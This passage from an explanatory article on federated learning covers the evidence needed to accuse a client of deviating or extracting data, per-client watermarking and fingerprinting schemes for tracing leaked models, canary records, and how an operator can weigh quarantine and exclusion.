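| Claim | Evidence needed | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Something changed | A score above a threshold that the operator has tested on honest rounds | Chance; new data; the operator's own change to the software or settings |
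| This client deviated | Signed messages from the client, and a repeat of its calculation that gives a different result | Hardware differences or faults; a configuration error |
| This client extracted data | A leaked model or record that leads back to the client, or files and logs from its machines | Theft from the client by someone else; a leak by the operator's own staff |

An alarm from a sum of updates supports only the first claim. Even an alarm about one client's update may only mean that the client's data changed. An independent auditor can check for a deviation by repeating one of the client's training steps on the client's own records and comparing the result with the update the client sent. If they match, the client trained correctly in that round.

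A deviation may also be accidental. Malkani notes that faulty hardware, badly calibrated scanners and labelling mistakes can distort a hospital's updates. Even when a deviation is deliberate, detecting it doesn't establish its purpose. The challenge-response audit, for example, labelled most of the clients running a generative attack only as manipulators.

Proving extraction is harder still, because a passive client never deviates from the training protocol. If a competitor releases a suspicious model, the operator might use membership inference to try to show that the model was trained on the federation's records. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this isn't sound evidence. To convince a third party, the operator has to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for models that never used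 the data. But nobody outside the competitor knows exactly what its model was trained on, and retraining a large model without the disputed records costs too much.

Another weakness is that these tests often flag records that merely resemble a training record (Rezaei and Liu, 2022, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*), and an accused company could demonstrate this to a judge. Stronger evidence comes from marks and records that the operator or its clients prepared before the leak.

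### Giving each client a marked copy

In ordinary federated learning every client receives the same model, so a leaked copy doesn't reveal who leaked it. The server can change this by giving each client a slightly different version. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedTracker*, describe a method for image classifiers:

1. Before training, the server assigns each client $k$ a secret fingerprint $F_k$, which is a list of 128 values that are each 1 or −1. It chooses fingerprints that differ from each other in as many places as possible. It also generates a secret table of random numbers $A_k$ for each client.

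2. After every round, the server combines the updates as usual and makes one copy of the new model for each client.

3. In each copy, it slightly adjusts the scaling weights $W$ in some of the normalisation layers until the signs match the client's fingerprint:

$$\text{sign}(A_k W) = F_k$$

4. It sends each client its own copy.

5. If a suspicious model turns up, the server reads the same weights $W'$ from it and calculates $b = A_k W'$ for each client. It then adds up how well the signs match:

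$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j \min\big(\delta,\; b[j]\,F_k[j]\big)$$

The client with the highest score is the suspect. The cap $\delta$ prevents a few strong matches from outweighing many mismatches.

Suppose a fingerprint has only four values, (1, −1, 1, 1), and the cap is 0.1. If the suspicious model gives $b$ = (0.3, −0.2, 0.05, 0.4), all the signs match and the score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.35. If another client's fingerprint is (−1, −1, 1, −1) and its own secret table gives $b$ = (0.2, −0.3, −0.1, 0.05), only one sign matches and the score is −0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.05 = −0.25.

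Shao and colleagues tested this with four image networks and 10 to 50 clients, and it always identified the right client. The models' accuracy fell by no more than 1%. When a client trained its copy for another 30 passes through its own data, the scores hardly changed. In one test with 30 clients, a simpler score that just counted the matching signs identified only 23% of the copies correctly.

The perfect identification rate applies to models that came from a client. The method always gives some client the highest score, even if the model came from somewhere else. The server should therefore first check for a second mark that all the copies share, a set of artificial images that the model has learned to label in a particular way.

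The server needs only the combined update to add these marks, so the method works with secure aggregation. But the operator needs the leaked model's weights to read the fingerprint, and may be unable to get them if the thief only lets customers query the model.

### Marks that an operator can read by querying

*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks language models in a way that can be checked without access to the weights. The server picks a different word for each client and changes the numbers that represent this word in the client's copy of the model, so that the copy gives a fixed answer whenever the word appears in a prompt. Clients often fine-tune without changing the numbers that represent words, which leaves the mark in place.

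The operator traces a leaked model by trying every client's word on it. It names a client only if that client's word produces the fixed answer at least 90% of the time and no other client's word does. In tests with ten clients, each client's copy gave the fixed answer to its own word 95% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed within one or two percentage points of the unmarked model's. After further training on other data, the copies still gave the fixed answer to their own words above or close to 90% of the time in almost all cases, compared with less than 10% for other clients' words.

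Adding marks is simplest if the server can start each round from one combined model. Some methods also have to protect the marks from averaging, which would blend them together. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this by reserving a small part of the model for marks and leaving it out of the average. This lowered accuracy by 0.54% on average, but the method requires the server to see each client's update.

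These marks are especially useful against passive clients. The operator adds them before the client receives the model, so they don't depend on anything the client does during training. If a client follows every instruction and later sells its copy, the copy still carries that client's mark. But if the client reconstructs records on its own machines and never shares the model, the operator has no copy to examine.

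A mark identifies which copy leaked, not who leaked it. Someone may have broken into the client's systems, or an insider at the operator may have taken the client's copy from the server. An insider who knows the secret marks could even create a copy that incriminates an innocent client. Zhao and colleagues suggest registering the marks and their dates with a trusted authority, which would at least prevent someone from inventing a mark after the leak. The operator should also record who has access to the marked copies.

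Marks also interfere with some checks on the operator. If every client's copy carries a different mark, clients can't use one published hash to confirm that they all received the same model. The operator could publish a hash of the unmarked model and have an independent reviewer confirm that each copy differs from it only in its mark. The challenge-response audit would also need a separate correct answer for each copy.

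### When several clients work together

Clients may be able to obscure the marks by combining their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the resulting model may not reliably match any of those clients. Shao and colleagues didn't test this, and Zhao and colleagues assume that clients don't combine their copies.

*BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes marks designed to address this problem in image classifiers. Each client's copy learns its own random list of labels for the same 250 test images. If two clients combine their copies, the new model should still give each image a label from one of their lists. During training, the server simulates such combinations and adjusts the marks and the test images to make this more likely.

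The operator shows the test images to a suspicious model and keeps a score for every client. For each image, the score changes by

$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \;\text{ if the label matches the client's list}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \;\text{ if it doesn't}$$

where $p$ is the probability of assigning that label when the server made the lists. If there are ten equally likely labels, $p$ is 0.1, so a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent client matches about one label in ten, and its score averages zero. The operator accuses a client only if its score passes a threshold that, in theory, an innocent client has at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching.

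In simulations with 20 clients, the method identified at least one culprit every time two clients combined their final copies of the model. When five clients did so, it still identified at least one every time on one image task, but failed 54% of the time on another. After further changes to the combined model, detection remained likely with up to three culprits on the easier dataset and four on the harder one.

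The one-in-a-million limit on false accusations assumes that the test images have no natural connection to the labels, and adjusting the images weakens this assumption. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with a limit of 10%. Of 250 unrelated models, 8.4% led to an accusation, which is consistent with the theory but close to the limit. They saw no false accusations with the stricter limit, but confirming a rate as low as one in a million would require far more tests.

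The test images change during training, so the operator should keep every version. For one network, when two clients combined their copies from round 250, the final test images failed to trace 72% of the resulting models, while the images from round 250 failed to trace 8%.

These experiments cover only image classifiers and clients with similar data. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related method to language models, giving each mark to a random subset of the copies. Each time a mark appears, the operator adds a point to every copy that was given that mark.

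### Planting canary records

Canaries, the artificial records that auditors use to test differential privacy, can also help trace a leak. A hospital might add an invented patient to its training data, with a randomly chosen nine-digit number. If that number later appears in a stolen dataset, it is unlikely to be a coincidence, because even a list of a million random nine-digit numbers would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

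The canary shows whose data leaked, but not who took it. If all clients share one model, any of them could have extracted the number, and someone could also have copied it from the hospital's own files. The hospital can narrow down the source by adding a different canary at each stage of the run. If a canary was first added in round 60, nobody could have extracted it from an earlier model. To identify the client, the server would have to put a different canary into each client's copy of the model.

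Canaries can also show that a suspicious model learned from the federation's data. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) describes a test with 20 canaries, such as invented network addresses. The researchers put ten copies of each among 3,000 real records. They then ranked each canary against 100 similar addresses by the model's loss, with the lowest loss first, and calculated its exposure:

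$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(101) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A canary in first place has an exposure of 6.7 bits, while one in the middle has about 1 bit. If the operator chose the canary at random from the 101 addresses, a model that had never seen it would rank it first once in 101 tries. Three such canaries would all rank first about once in a million tries, if the results are independent. This gives the operator a false-positive rate, which ordinary membership inference lacks, so Zhang and colleagues accept canaries as a sound form of proof.

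If a canary doesn't reappear, the other records may still have been stolen. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that it is uncertain how far results for canaries apply to real records, and that adding more canaries can greatly increase memorisation. Ten copies of an invented record are also easier to memorise than one real record. A canary also can't expose a thief who never publishes or uses it. A canary that includes an email address might expose a theft sooner, because the hospital could watch for messages to that address.

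### Responding to an alarm

The response should depend on which claim the evidence supports. After a single alarm, the operator can save the relevant messages and models, check its own systems for errors and test the client again, none of which harms an honest client.

If the evidence grows, the operator can quarantine the client by leaving its updates out of the average and not sending it new models. A quarantine should have a time limit and a named person who decides how it ends, or it may turn into an exclusion that nobody has justified.

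The next step is an audit at the client's site, which the operator can require only if the contract allows it. The contract should say which logs the client must keep, who may inspect its machines and what level of evidence triggers an inspection. An independent auditor can repeat training steps and look for extraction software without showing the client's records to the operator. A clean result is only partly reassuring, because the client may have copied the models to a machine the auditor never sees.

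Permanent exclusion makes sense once there is good evidence of a deliberate deviation or of extraction. It stops the client from receiving new models, and the contract can require the client to delete the ones it already has, although the operator can't check whether it has done so.

Excluding an honest client can make a model much less accurate. Malkani measured this by training simple models with and without particular hospitals. One federation consisted of six centres with images of skin lesions, and the largest held 53% of the training data. Without that centre, the accuracy of a model trained with ordinary weighted averaging fell by 15.9 percentage points. Several robust rules also reduced this centre's influence the most, because its updates were far from the others. An anomaly detector might therefore flag the client whose exclusion would reduce accuracy the most.

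In the heart-disease federation, losing the largest hospital lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points with weighted averaging, but by 15 to 19 points with three robust rules that ignored the hospitals' sizes. Accuracy can fall further for patients at an excluded hospital, by 34 points for heart patients and 42 points for skin patients in the worst cases. A small hospital with rare cases may hardly affect the average, so the operator can detect this harm only by checking accuracy for each hospital separately.

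The operator can weigh these costs against the base rates. Let $p$ be the probability that the client is extracting data, $B$ the benefit of excluding it if it is, and $C$ the cost of excluding it if it isn't. Exclusion is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{B}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

After one alarm in the opening example, $p$ is 1.8%, so the benefit would have to be about 56 times $C$ to justify exclusion. After two independent alarms, $p$ is 94%, and exclusion is worthwhile even if the benefit is a fifteenth of $C$. A short quarantine has a much smaller $C$, so the operator can justify it with weaker evidence.
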